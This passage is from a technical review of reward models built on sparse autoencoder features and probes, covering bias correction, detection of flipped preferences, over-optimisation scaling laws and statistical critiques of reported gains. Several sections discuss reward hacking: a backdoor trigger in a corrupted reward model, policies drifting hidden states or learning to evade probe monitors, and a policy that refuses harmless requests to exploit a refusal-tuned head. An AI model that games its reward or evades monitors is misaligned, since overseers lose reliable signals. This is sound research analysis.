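The *Llama Scope* SAEs in these tests were trained on a base model, so Sun and colleagues checked whether they could reconstruct a reward model's hidden states. Reconstruction was good in layers 0 to 9, but the error was orders of magnitude larger in higher layers, so SteerRM uses only the first ten layers. Most formatting features are in layers 1 to 3, within this range. Correcting a bias that appears only in the upper layers would need a different SAE.

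Sun and colleagues suggest that preference fine-tuning changed the upper layers. But they also say that reconstruction error and the number of active features closely match those on the base model. If this match holds in the upper layers, the SAEs fail there on the base model too, and reward training isn't the cause.

Even in the first ten layers, reconstruction alone changed the reward by 0.65 to 1.14 on average. SteerRM replaces hidden states with reconstructions, so its effect combines reconstruction error with the effect of removing features. Running the reconstruction without removing any features would separate the two.

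As a comparison without an SAE, Sun and colleagues averaged the difference between the hidden states of Markdown and plain answers, then subtracted this vector from the hidden states in each selected layer. Overall accuracy fell to between 48% and 60%. This comparison is too crude to support their conclusion that effective correction requires an SAE, because it subtracts the full vector from plain answers as well and repeats this in every selected layer. For the Skywork model, accuracy was 21% on Easy pairs and 82% on Hard pairs, so the subtraction reversed the preference for formatting instead of removing it.

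The method also worked on a reward model based on Gemma 2 2B, where Hard accuracy rose from 39.1% to 44.8%. In a smaller test with 200 pairs, adding polite phrases to wrong answers lowered a reward model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%, and removing politeness features raised it to 66.0%.

### Detecting flipped preferences

Some reward model faults are harder to describe than a bias toward certain formatting. For example, a small change that preserves an answer's meaning can make a reward model prefer the worse answer. In *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), researchers at ETH Zürich looked for signs of such changes in SAE features.

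The experiments used four reward models, including one trained on deliberately corrupted data. The researchers reworded answers, added remarks with no new content or, for the corrupted model, used a hidden trigger. They kept only pairs of answers that the reward model ranked correctly before the change and incorrectly after it.

For each reward model, the researchers trained an SAE on its hidden states and averaged the feature activations over an answer's tokens. They then trained a small network to recognise altered pairs from the absolute differences between the two answers' features. They trained a second network the same way, using averaged hidden states instead of SAE features. The table gives accuracy for a Skywork reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B, where guessing would give 50%.

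| Altered pairs | Hidden states | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, reworded | 50.9% | 94.6% |
| Safety, added remarks | 68.9% | 93.9% |
| TruthfulQA, reworded | 68.1% | 85.3% |
| TruthfulQA, added remarks | 98.1% | 100.0% |

SAE features were much better than averaged hidden states for detecting rewording, even though the SAE computes its features from the same hidden states and can't add information to them. One likely reason is that the SAE was applied to each token before averaging. If a number in the hidden state is 1 for one token and −1 for another, the average is zero, as if neither token had carried a signal. An SAE feature that keeps only positive values would have activations of 1 and 0, with an average of 0.5. Averaging the hidden states directly therefore loses information that the features preserve. A network that read every token's hidden state might do much better than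 50.9%.

In these tests, the researchers trained a separate detector for each kind of change and each dataset. They report that SAE features also kept their advantage on unseen variants of the changes and against additional baselines.

### Correcting a flipped preference

The Zürich researchers tried two ways to repair the scores. Feature steering suppresses the features that the changes activate most. Residual correction leaves the reward model unchanged and adds to its output a second score, which a small linear layer computes from all the SAE features. This layer learns to restore the right order in altered pairs and to add as little as possible to the scores in unaltered ones.

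The table shows results for the same Skywork model on safety pairs. "Restored" is the share of altered pairs the model ranked correctly after the repair, and "kept" is the share of original pairs it still ranked correctly.

| Change | Method | Restored | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded | Steering hidden states | 8.0% | 93.2% |
| Reworded | Steering SAE features | 29.5% | 85.8% |
| Reworded | Residual correction | 20.5% | 93.8% |
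| Added remarks | Steering hidden states | 10.3% | 86.5% |
| Added remarks | Steering SAE features | 25.2% | 83.9% |
| Added remarks | Residual correction | 81.3% | 96.1% |

The detector identified rewording with 94.6% accuracy, but the better repair method restored fewer than a third of the preferences. The researchers attribute feature steering's weak result to the way rewording spreads its effect across many small changes. Detection is also easier because the detector compares both answers, whereas a reward model has to score each one alone. Residual correction restored more of the reworded pairs in some other cases, such as 51.7% on TruthfulQA with the same reward model.

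A repair that breaks some correct preferences raises overall accuracy only if enough pairs are altered. For rewording, residual correction restores the correct preference in 20.5% of altered pairs and breaks it in 6.2% of the others, so more than 23% of pairs would have to be altered. For added remarks, the threshold would be about 5%.

These thresholds may be too pessimistic. The reward model already ranked all the unaltered test pairs correctly, so a repair could only lower its accuracy on them, while in ordinary use a repair might also fix some existing errors. On RewardBench 2, residual correction left this reward model's accuracy almost unchanged (87.1% after training on reworded safety pairs, compared with 87.0%). Feature steering lowered it to 81.4%.

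### Editing the head for named attributes

SteerRM and feature steering change hidden states inside the reward model, which may affect every later layer in unexpected ways. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) edits only the weights of a linear reward head.

With BiasReducer, developers also don't have to guess what a feature means. They first list attributes such as length, confidence and sycophancy. A network similar to an SAE then learns to reconstruct the difference between the hidden states of chosen and rejected answers, with one feature reserved for each attribute. For length, training ties the reserved feature to differences in word count and to rewrites that make an answer longer or shorter.

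For each attribute, Liu and colleagues find the direction C in which hidden states vary together with the reserved feature. They then remove part of the head's weight vector w along this direction:

w′ = w − λ · (w · C)/(C · C) · C

If w is (3, 1) and C is (1, 1), then w · C is 4 and C · C is 2. With λ = 1, the new weights are (3, 1) − 2 × (1, 1) = (1, −1), and moving a hidden state along C no longer changes the score. With λ = 0.5, the new weights are (2, 0), and half the effect remains. For each attribute, Liu and colleagues choose the λ that changes scores most without lowering accuracy on ordinary preference pairs by more than a set amount.

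To choose edits for a new dataset, BiasReducer ranks the attributes by how strongly they vary with the reward and by how much their edits would change the scores. One version applies only the top-ranked edit, and the other combines several. Neither requires data on which answers people preferred.

The table shows the average accuracy gain for five reward models on three tests of bias.

| Test | One edit | Several edits |
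|---|---|---|
| Hard pairs from RM-Bench | 6.2 points | 8.3 points |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 15.7 points | 18.0 points |
| JudgeBiasBench | 6.0 points | 6.9 points |

Combining edits also beat the better of two retraining methods by 2.3 to 13.2 points. When Liu and colleagues used an edited reward model for best-of-n sampling and policy training, the answers were less wordy and less sycophantic, and Claude Sonnet 5 rated their quality about the same.

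These results show that a linear edit can reduce bias without suppressing SAE features in the hidden states, which weakens the claim that suppression is necessary. Combining edits reduced bias further, as expected if several attributes bias the score.

However, the tests favor this approach because style conflicts with the better answer in the Hard pairs and in Arena-StyleConflict, so reducing its influence should help. BiasReducer chooses edits without preference labels and can't determine whether an attribute's influence is justified. If longer answers were better in some dataset because they were more complete, length would still vary with the reward, and BiasReducer might reduce the effect of length. The limit on lost accuracy guards against this only for data similar to the ordinary pairs.

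A list of attributes also can't include a bias that nobody has thought of. WIMHF finds features without such a list, so it could supply candidates, but anyone using them would have to rely on descriptions written by a language model.

### Labels and unclear features

Published labels often describe poorly what a feature responds to. For SARM, GPT-4o read texts that activated each feature, described the feature, and rated the texts' consistency from 1 to 5. It wasn't asked to predict the feature's activity on new texts, so a high rating doesn't show that the label is accurate.

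Some of SARM's examples fit their labels loosely. One text for feature 60427, "ethical considerations", only invites the user to ask more questions, so the feature may partly reward a polite closing line. One sentence about reusable code is an example for both "calculations and programming" and "general advice". Both features have positive weights, and a developer who reduced only one would leave the other in place.

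Editing a reward model according to the feature labels in SAFER could make it worse. The top-ranked feature, number 1472, is labelled as being about harmful or discriminatory content, but its score of +0.59 means that it is more active in chosen answers, possibly because refusals often mention the harm they decline to assist with. GPT-4o described feature 11702 as emphasising the avoidance of harm, yet SAFER lists it among the negative features. In one example pair, the rejected answer refuses to give tips for a video game. A developer who trusted the labels would wrongly weaken the first feature and strengthen the second.

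WIMHF tests its descriptions on 300 new pairs. GPT-5-mini reads each pair and decides from the description which answer has more of the feature. WIMHF keeps the description if these judgments have a statistically significant correlation with the feature's actual activations. With 300 pairs and a correction for 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 would be enough, although it would explain only 3% of the variation. Movva and colleagues recommend treating descriptions as a starting point and reading examples with a range of activations.

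Many features may have no clear meaning. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that SAE training does not guarantee features that match human concepts. They also have no descriptions for some features, because those features were rarely active. They don't report what share of a typical score comes from features with clear descriptions, so SARM could give an exact list of contributions that a person still couldn't interpret.

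Features can be useful even when their labels are wrong. One feature that SteerRM identifies responds to the asterisks that mark bold text, but GPT-4o-mini's label describes sections that highlight key attributes of items. Another responds to emphasis markers but has a label about data structures in Python. A search of the labels for "formatting" would have missed both. SteerRM found them by comparing answers that differed only in formatting, which doesn't depend on labels.

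## Training a policy on the score

A policy trained with a reward model writes answers the reward model has never seen, and training can amplify the reward model's errors along with its correct judgements. Accuracy on held-out pairs is therefore a weak guide to how reliable a score stays during training. The SARM paper trains no policy with its reward model, while the SparseRM paper does but uses the score only to filter training data.

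### A filter for the policy's own pairs

Liu and colleagues train the policy in five rounds, each with four steps:

1. The policy gets a question, preceded by a few demonstrations, and writes one correct and one incorrect answer, both of which should sound plausible.
2. The answer meant to be correct becomes the chosen answer of a preference pair, and the other becomes the rejected one.
3. SparseRM scores both answers. If the chosen answer has the lower score, the pair is discarded.
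4. The policy trains on the remaining pairs with DPO, using LoRA and a β of 0.1, for three epochs.

The updated policy then generates the pairs for the next round. After the fifth round, Liu and colleagues report the checkpoint with the best evaluation accuracy.

In this procedure, the policy determines which answer counts as better when it writes the pair, and SparseRM can only accept or reject the pair. This filter is needed because the policy sometimes hallucinates or misunderstands the request, so its "correct" answer is no better than the other one.

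For example, in one demonstration, the question is how a telescope works. The correct answer mentions lenses, and the incorrect answer mentions wormholes. The pair would be kept if SparseRM scored the correct answer higher, whether the scores were 0.7 and −0.5 or 0.1 and 0. If the incorrect answer scored higher, the pair would be dropped, not relabelled. A scoring mistake can therefore remove a good pair or keep a bad one, but it never reverses a label.

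For truthfulness, SparseRM was trained on TruthfulQA, but the policy wrote its pairs for science exam questions from ARC-Challenge. SparseRM therefore had to filter answers to a different kind of question from those it had learned from. For each safety task, the prompts came from the same dataset SparseRM was trained on.

### Results with and without the filter

The table compares policies trained without a filter to policies trained with different reward models as the filter. For the two safety datasets, it gives the share of held-out pairs in which the policy assigns the better answer a higher probability. For TruthfulQA, it gives the share of multiple-choice questions in which a correct option gets the highest probability.

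| Policy | Filter | PKU-SafeRLHF | Red-teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | None | 73.4 | 61.8 | 56.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | StandardRM | 77.9 | 65.2 | 56.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B | GeneralizableRM | 79.4 | 67.8 | 59.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | JudgeLM | 75.0 | 66.0 | 58.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | GRAM | 79.0 | 65.8 | 60.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | SparseRM | 79.5 | 67.0 | 59.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 78.1 | 58.9 | 62.0 |
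| Gemma 2 9B | StandardRM | 78.7 | 59.3 | 62.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | GeneralizableRM | 78.9 | 61.2 | 64.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | JudgeLM | 78.8 | 60.1 | 63.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | GRAM | 79.3 | 60.7 | 64.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | SparseRM | 79.9 | 60.4 | 65.2 |

Every filter gave better results than no filter on every test. On PKU-SafeRLHF, SparseRM raised accuracy by 6.1 points for the 2B policy but only 1.8 points for the 9B policy. With 1,000 test pairs, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the gain for the larger policy could be mostly noise.

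The differences between the reward models are smaller still. SparseRM came first on two of the three tests with the 9B policy, and GeneralizableRM came first on red-teaming with both policies. With Llama 3.1 8B, SparseRM led GRAM by 0.2 and 0.7 points on the safety datasets and trailed GeneralizableRM by 0.3 points on TruthfulQA. These results suggest that a head with 130,000 weights can filter pairs about as well as reward models that required fine-tuning, but they don't establish that SparseRM is the best filter.

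Liu and colleagues measured safety indirectly, by comparing the probabilities of two existing answers. Nobody read or rated the answers that the trained policies write. The comparison is close to what DPO optimises, and DPO can widen the gap between the two probabilities by making the worse answer less likely, without making the policy any better at writing good answers.

The metric may also depend on length. The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so long answers usually have lower probabilities. A 60-token refusal with an average token probability of 0.6 has a log-probability of about −31. A four-token reply with token probabilities of 0.1 has a log-probability of about −9, so the metric would count it as the preferred answer. The red-teaming demonstrations contrast long refusals with curt replies. If the test pairs do too, and Liu and colleagues did not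 correct for length, this could explain why accuracy on them is only about 60% and why the 9B policy does worse than the 2B one.

Reporting the best of five checkpoints can also inflate the result, by about 1.5 points on average if all five were equally good and their measurement errors were independent. The same rule probably applied to every filter, so it shouldn't favour SparseRM. But it would hide any decline in the later rounds, where over-optimisation would appear.

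### Probes as the reward

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) use hidden states more directly, to compute the reward in reinforcement learning. Their team at Goodfire, an interpretability company, wanted Gemma 3 12B to make fewer false claims in long factual answers. Despite the paper's title, the reward comes from probes rather than an SAE. These probes are small attention-based networks that read the model's hidden states.

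The policy first answers a question about a subject such as biology, law or history. The pipeline then works as follows:

1. One probe locates the factual claims in the answer.
2. Another probe estimates the probability that each claim is false.
3. If that probability is high, the policy looks at the claim again in a separate context. It decides whether to maintain, retract or correct the claim, and writes a reply that does so.
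4. A reward probe estimates the probability that the reply resolves the error. There is one such probe for retractions and one for corrections.

The final reward is the reward probe's output multiplied by two ratings from the original Gemma model, one for legibility and one for staying on topic. Prasad and colleagues trained all the probes to reproduce labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could search the web to check claims. They trained the policy for 360 steps. At test time, the policy writes 32 replies for each suspect claim, and the reward probes help choose one. The system inserts that reply into the answer, and the policy continues from there.

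Hallucinations fell by 58% compared with the original model. The reduction has three parts:

- The trained policy makes fewer false claims even without any help, which accounts for 10 points.
- Inserted corrections make the rest of the answer more accurate, which accounts for 35 points.
- The corrections resolve existing errors, which accounts for 13 points.

Reinforcement learning is responsible for only part of the result, because the original model, with the same probes and inserted corrections, reduced hallucinations by around 31% without any training. The probes caught only 56% of the trained policy's hallucinations, and the replies resolved 58% of those, more often by retracting the claim than by correcting it.

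Computing the rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,818. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search would have cost $344,064, or 90 times as much. Gemma itself could also have judged the replies cheaply, but less well. When each method picked the best of 256 replies, the probes' choices succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than those based on Gemma's written ratings.

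A policy could satisfy such a reward by becoming vague or making fewer claims, so Prasad and colleagues checked for this. The average answer had 63.6 claims before training and 63.4 after. Gemini rated the trained policy's answer better in 50.9% of 1,000 comparisons. Scores on most standard benchmarks barely changed, though the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2. The share of successful corrections was still rising at step 360.

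These results show no sign of over-optimisation, but Gemini supplied both the labels for the probes and the final measurements. If Gemini consistently misjudges a claim, that claim could raise both the reward and the measured quality. Prasad and colleagues audited labels by hand to limit this risk.

### SAE features in the training objective

SAE features can also shape training when there is no reward model at all. Three methods do this in different ways.

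*Constrain Alignment with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yin, Leong et al., 2024) uses SAE features to keep the policy close to its starting point. Some variants of DPO do this with a KL penalty at every position in the text, which requires the probability of every token in the vocabulary. For a text of 1,024 tokens and Gemma's vocabulary, that is about 262 million numbers. The paper's method, FPO, instead penalises the squared difference between the SAE activations of the policy and the original model. It pools activations over the text and compares only the strongest features, and the original model's values can be stored in advance. FPO improved win rates on two chat benchmarks by up to 5 percentage points over competing methods, and it used 17.6% fewer computational resources than a variant with the KL penalty.

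Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, freeze the language model and train an adapter that strengthens or weakens SAE features as the model generates text. They call the method feature steering with reinforcement learning (FSRL). Despite the name, it trains on fixed preference pairs with a loss similar to DPO's. Because every change passes through a feature, researchers can see which features reduce the loss. Switching off the adapter's changes to 1,889 style features, such as those for punctuation and lists, raised the 9B model's loss from 2.46 to 3.21. Switching off its changes to 2,920 features for concepts such as honesty and safety raised the loss only to 2.67.

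A model can do well on a preference objective and still lose other abilities. With the adapter, the same 9B model reached a lower preference loss than a fully fine-tuned model (2.46 compared with 2.74), but its accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics test fell from 75.7% to zero. The fully fine-tuned model scored 77.8%. Ferrao and colleagues suspect that the features useful for preferences are entangled with those needed for mathematics. They present FSRL as a diagnostic tool, not as a replacement for fine-tuning.

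Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEPO*, address problems whose answers a program can check. The program marks a whole solution right or wrong, so ordinary reinforcement learning gives every token in it the same credit. SAEPO has the policy write several solutions to a problem and compares their tokens using SAE features. A token gets extra credit if it resembles tokens in the correct solutions more than tokens in the incorrect ones:

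credit = outcome credit + α · (similarity to correct solutions − similarity to incorrect solutions)

SAEPO standardises the difference in similarity before adding it, with a weight set by α. On Qwen3 1.7B, SAEPO raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 35.6% to 38.7%. In a separate check, inserting an error into a correct step lowered the semantic score of the edited tokens, and fixing an error raised it by a smaller amount.

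Zhao and colleagues also tried plain hidden states in place of SAE features, and the average was 36.5%, 2.1 points lower than with the SAE. This is only weak evidence for the SAE, because nearly all of the difference comes from two small competition tests, AMC and AIME 2025, where the scores differ by about eight questions. On the other four benchmarks, the two versions were almost equal on average.

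### The scaling laws of 2022

Over-optimisation is hard to measure with human judges because tracking true quality through training takes a great many judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 preference pairs. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these pairs, then optimised policies against the smaller models and measured the results with the gold model.

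They found that the gold score R depends on how far the policy has moved from its starting point. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the formulas are

best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the initial improvement and β describes how quickly the reward model's errors reduce it. Each method has its own fitted α and β, which are unrelated to the weights in the training objectives above. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning.

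Suppose, with invented values, that α is 1 and β is 0.2 for best-of-n sampling. The gold score R then peaks at 1.25, where d = 2.5 and the KL divergence is 6.25. The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling is log n − (n − 1)/n, so R peaks when n is about 1,400 answers. With more answers, the reward model's score would keep rising while the gold score fell.

Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n formula after seeing data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more preference pairs both led to higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 pairs, reward models of every size did little better than chance. SparseRM exceeded 90% accuracy with half as many pairs, presumably because its narrow tasks are easier than judging general instructions and its frozen backbone already represents much of the relevant information.

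A KL penalty did not improve the trade-off in these experiments. It made the policy stop earlier, but the gold score at a given distance was the same as without it. The researchers caution that this result could depend on their training settings.

For true quality to fall, the reward model's errors must be systematic. For instance, it might overrate some unusual kind of answer that the policy learns to write. Random noise alone would not cause a decline. If the score is true quality plus independent noise, choosing high-scoring answers selects for both. If both are normally distributed, with a variance of 1 for quality and 0.25 for noise, 80% of any increase in the score would come from better true quality, however far the optimisation went.

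### Later scaling laws

Policies can over-optimise even when they are trained without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgements to measure quality. Win rates followed the 2022 formula for reinforcement learning. Correcting the objective for length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse. SparseRM also trains its policies with DPO, so they could over-optimise even if every pair that passed the filter was labelled correctly.

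The 2022 study did not find a clear rule for how the amount of preference data matters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the achievable gain in true quality grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

This formula comes from two limits. The first is the KL budget: a policy that stays within a budget of K can gain at most σ√(2K), where σ is the standard deviation of quality among answers. The second is the amount of data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, so at best they identify the best of 2M, and the maximum of 2M normally distributed values grows only as √(log 2M). If all the compared answers are relevant to the prompt, this second limit is σ√(2 log(1 + 2M)).

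This second limit is 3.9σ for 1,000 pairs, as in SparseRM, and 4.9σ for 80,000 pairs, as in SARM, so eighty times as much data raises it by only about a quarter. The rule also implies that a developer should increase the KL budget in proportion to log M, because a larger increase risks over-optimising against a reward model that can't improve the policy any further.

The proof assumes that the quality of each answer is independent of all others, so a comparison provides no information about answers outside it. Real reward models generalise to new answers, so the exact limits should not be applied to them. The formula's overall form matched experiments better. Aouad and colleagues used a 70B reward model to label up to 300,000 comparisons and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Their formula explained 97 to 99% of the variation in the results.

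### Misleading text and misleading hidden states

A reward based on hidden states can fail in two ways. The policy may learn to produce text that scores well without being good, as it can with any reward model. If the reward is read from the policy's own hidden states, it can also become inaccurate as training changes those states.

The second failure can occur without any change in the text. The toy head from SparseRM's example is equivalent to the weight vector (0.5, −0.3, −0.4), so if training shifts an answer's hidden state by (1, 0, 0), its score rises by 0.5 even though the text is the same. The ranking doesn't change if every answer shifts by the same amount, but shifts that vary between answers can reverse it.

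How strongly training encourages such shifts depends on the algorithm. If the score r depends on both the text y and the policy's weights, the gradient of the average reward has two terms:

gradient = average of r · ∇log π(y|x) + average of ∇r

The first term makes high-scoring text more likely. The second changes the hidden states behind a given text so that it scores higher. Standard reinforcement learning uses only the first term, so it does not directly push the hidden states towards a higher score, though they can still drift as a side effect of the policy learning to write differently. A method that sent gradients through the readout into the policy would include the second term and directly reward this drift.

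Reading a frozen copy of the original model avoids this failure, but not every method does so:

| Method | Use of the hidden states | Model they come from |
|---|---|---|
| SparseRM | Filtering pairs | Original backbone |
| *Features as Rewards* | Reward during training | Original model |
| *Features as Rewards* | Finding false claims at test time | Trained policy |
| SAEPO | Credit for tokens | Current policy |
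| R2M | Reward, with a head that is updated | Current policy |

Drift affects SAEPO less than it would affect a reward model. SAEPO compares solutions written by the same version of the policy, so much of any drift affects both sides of the comparison, and a program still checks which solutions are correct. FPO's penalty discourages changes in the policy's features and might help keep a readout accurate, but Yin and colleagues did not use it for that purpose.

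Prasad and colleagues tested whether their reward probes still worked on the trained policy's hidden states. The probes chose the best of 32 replies, once using the original model's states and once using the policy's. The shares of corrected and retracted claims were essentially the same in both cases, so a developer can run the finished system without keeping a second 12B model in memory.

This result comes from a single training run in which the reward was always read from the original model. It shows that the readout remained usable after ordinary training. The paper does not test whether the readout would remain usable if the reward came from the policy's own states, and it acknowledges that a policy trained against a monitor may learn to evade it. It concludes that, in this experiment, making better corrections was easier for the policy than evading the probes, but longer optimisation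 could change that.

Even a frozen readout doesn't protect against misleading text. The policy can't change the original model's weights, but it chooses every word of that model's input, so it can produce almost any hidden state that text can produce.

### Whether a small head helps

A small head on existing features might resist over-optimisation because it can represent fewer functions. Prasad and colleagues argue that a highly expressive reward model can fit a limited dataset in many ways, some of which would reward the wrong behaviour. In SparseRM, the score doesn't change when the hidden state moves perpendicular to all 256 selected directions. If the backbone represents an irrelevant quirk only in those perpendicular directions, the policy gains nothing by exploiting it.

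Restricting the reward head to selected directions could make the score easier to exploit, because a high score then depends on fewer signals. If those directions mostly detect the typical wording of a refusal, a policy could score well by refusing everything, including harmless requests. The head could penalise this only if it also had information about whether the request was harmful.

Results on model size seem to support the second argument. Larger reward models did better in Gao and colleagues' experiments, and in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, models with less capacity relied more on simple features such as length. But these experiments varied the size of the whole network, so they didn't test what happens when only the head is small. SparseRM combines a very small head with a 9B backbone, which may recognise subtle differences that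 a small network would miss.

The choice of directions probably matters more than their number. A few directions that track the reasons people prefer an answer would be hard to exploit, since the policy would have to write better answers to raise the score. SparseRM's selection can't distinguish these reasons from habits of wording that correlate with them.

### Compressed reward models

The closest evidence that restricting a reward model's inputs can help comes from a method without an SAE. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, train a reward model to discard information that doesn't help predict preferences. The backbone and an added layer turn each answer into a compressed representation S, and a small network computes the score from S. Training maximises

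information in S about the preference − β · (remaining information in S about the text)

For each answer, the network outputs a mean and a variance for every entry of the vector S, then samples S from the normal distribution they define. The loss combines the Bradley-Terry loss with a penalty that grows as this distribution moves away from a standard normal. Encoding a detail of the text increases the penalty, so the network should keep only details that improve its predictions enough to outweigh the added penalty.

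Miao and colleagues tested this by training a 1.4B-parameter policy with PPO, using a 7B-parameter gold model. With a conventional reward model, the gold score eventually declined while the reward model's own score continued to rise. With InfoRM, both scores rose throughout training. The same happened when 25% of the preference labels were deliberately wrong, though the gold score's decline with the conventional reward model was much worse.

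The compressed representation can also be used to detect over-optimisation. When a policy began to over-optimise, many of its answers became outliers in this representation, far from those it had written before reinforcement learning. Miao and colleagues turned this into an index that a developer could use to stop training early. A later paper, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), measures the separation with the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much ordinary answers vary in each direction. Answers that GPT-4 identified as exploiting the reward had much larger distances than normal ones and formed a distinct group.

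InfoRM supports the idea that a score based on less information can be harder to exploit. It is weaker evidence for SparseRM, which restricts information differently. InfoRM trains the whole network and penalizes every detail it retains. SparseRM selects 256 directions in advance and uses each one at full precision, including any irrelevant information it carries. SARM is closer to InfoRM in that reward training can change what its features contain, but its loss doesn't penalize irrelevant information.

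The warning system would be easier to transfer to SparseRM, which already computes 256 projections for every answer. A developer could check whether the projections of the policy's new answers lie unusually far from those of the training answers. This would work only if answers that exploit the reward model differ noticeably from the training answers along the selected directions.

### The pressure applied by filtering

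SparseRM's policy results can't show whether it resists over-optimisation, because filtering pairs applies so little optimisation pressure. One can estimate this pressure with the KL divergence used in the scaling laws. Keeping a fraction p of the pairs changes their distribution by a divergence of −log p. The table compares this with best-of-n sampling.

| Selection | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| Keep 90% of pairs | 0.11 |
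| Keep 50% of pairs | 0.69 |
| Best of 2 answers | 0.19 |
| Best of 16 answers | 1.84 |
| Best of 1,000 answers | 5.91 |
| Best of 60,000 answers | 10.0 |

Liu and colleagues don't report what share of pairs SparseRM discarded. Even if it discarded half, that would be weaker selection than taking the best of five answers. The effect can accumulate over five rounds, but discarding 10% of the pairs in each round would still produce a total KL divergence of only about 0.5 nats.

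These figures describe only the selection of pairs, and DPO may move the policy much further than they suggest. But most of that movement follows labels that the policy assigned, and SparseRM affects only which pairs are left out. The filter also uses only the ranking, so a policy gains nothing from raising its scores further once the chosen answer is ahead, whereas reinforcement learning rewards every further increase.

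A slight bias in SparseRM could still grow over many rounds. If SparseRM slightly preferred long refusals, pairs with a long refusal as the chosen answer would pass more often. DPO would then make such refusals more common, and they would appear in more of the next round's pairs. Five rounds with only the best checkpoint reported are not enough to detect this.

Plotting the score against true quality as optimisation increases would test whether the score stays reliable. A search of preprints from June 2025 onwards found no such curve for any reward built on SAE features. The closest results are the curves for InfoRM, which has no SAE, and the steadily improving correction rates in *Features as Rewards*, where the reward came from probes.

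The missing experiment would take fairly little compute, because it requires no policy training and all three reward models could score the same answers. A large reward model could label 1,000 pairs in place of human judges, and researchers would train SparseRM, a dense head on the same layer and a fine-tuned reward model on those pairs. Each would then choose the best of up to 1,000 answers to each prompt. If the large model's score peaked at a larger number of answers for SparseRM's choices than for the dense head's, the selected directions would be offering some protection against overoptimization. Reinforcement learning would be a harder test, since it can lead to answers that the original policy would almost never write.

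## Do sparse features generalise better than the full hidden state?

Liu and colleagues claim that SparseRM's selected directions generalise better to unfamiliar answers than the full hidden state does. As evidence, they compare SparseRM with DenseRM, a reward model whose head takes the full hidden state from layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B. The table gives both reward models' accuracy on held-out pairs and the results of the policies trained on the pairs each reward model filtered.

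| Measure | Reward model | PKU-SafeRLHF | Red-teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's accuracy | DenseRM | 94.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |
| Reward model's accuracy | SparseRM | 94.4 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
| Policy's result | No filter | 78.1 | 58.9 | 62.0 |
| Policy's result | DenseRM | 78.7 | 59.5 | 64.9 |
| Policy's result | SparseRM | 79.9 | 60.4 | 65.2 |

Liu and colleagues argue as follows:

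1. The two reward models judge held-out pairs about equally well.
2. SparseRM nevertheless leads to a better policy.
3. The policy writes the pairs that the reward models filter, and these differ from the pairs the reward models learned from. The reward model that copes better with this distribution shift will filter better.
4. The policy's answers resemble the training answers more closely in SparseRM's projections than in the full hidden state, so SparseRM faces a smaller shift.

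Reward models built on sparse features and those built on the full hidden state have nearly equal accuracy on held-out pairs, and some distribution shift is certain. The evidence that sparse features lead to a better policy or a smaller shift is much weaker.

### The size of the lead

SparseRM beats DenseRM by 1.2 points on PKU-SafeRLHF, 0.9 on the red-teaming data and 0.3 on TruthfulQA. These leads amount to 12 and 9 pairs out of 1,000 on the two safety tests, and two or three questions on TruthfulQA if the test used all 817.

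Each safety score has a standard error of 1.3 to 1.6 points. If the two policies' scores were independent, the difference would have a standard error of 1.8 points on PKU-SafeRLHF and 2.2 on the red-teaming data, so both leads could easily be due to chance.

A paired comparison could be more precise, because both policies faced the same test pairs. It would count only the pairs on which they disagree. If they disagree on D pairs, chance alone typically produces a net difference of √D. A net difference of 12 would be statistically significant only if the policies disagreed on fewer than about 38 of the 1,000 pairs, and a net difference of 9 only if they disagreed on about 21 or fewer. Two policies that start from the same model might agree this often, but Liu and colleagues don't report how often they disagreed.

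Besides the choice of test pairs, noise comes from the policy's random sampling of answers and from DPO training, which would produce a somewhat different policy if run again. Liu and colleagues report one figure per setting, the best of five checkpoints, without repeated runs or confidence intervals. SparseRM leads in all three tests, but if the two reward models were equally good, one or the other would still win all three a quarter of the time.

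SparseRM looks better against DenseRM when each is measured by its gain over no filter. On PKU-SafeRLHF, SparseRM added 1.8 points, three times DenseRM's 0.6, but both gains are small and noisy, so the ratio is very uncertain. GeneralizableRM, which reads the full hidden state, also led to a better policy than SparseRM on the red-teaming data.

The results across datasets also don't fit well with the explanation that SparseRM leads because it resists distribution shift. The shift should be largest for truthfulness, the only task in which the policy answered questions from a different dataset than the reward models' training pairs. SparseRM's lead should then be largest on TruthfulQA, but it is smallest there.

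### Cosine similarity

To measure the shift, Liu and colleagues took 1,000 red-teaming examples and had Gemma 2 9B write new preference pairs for them. They then compared the generated answers with the training answers using cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

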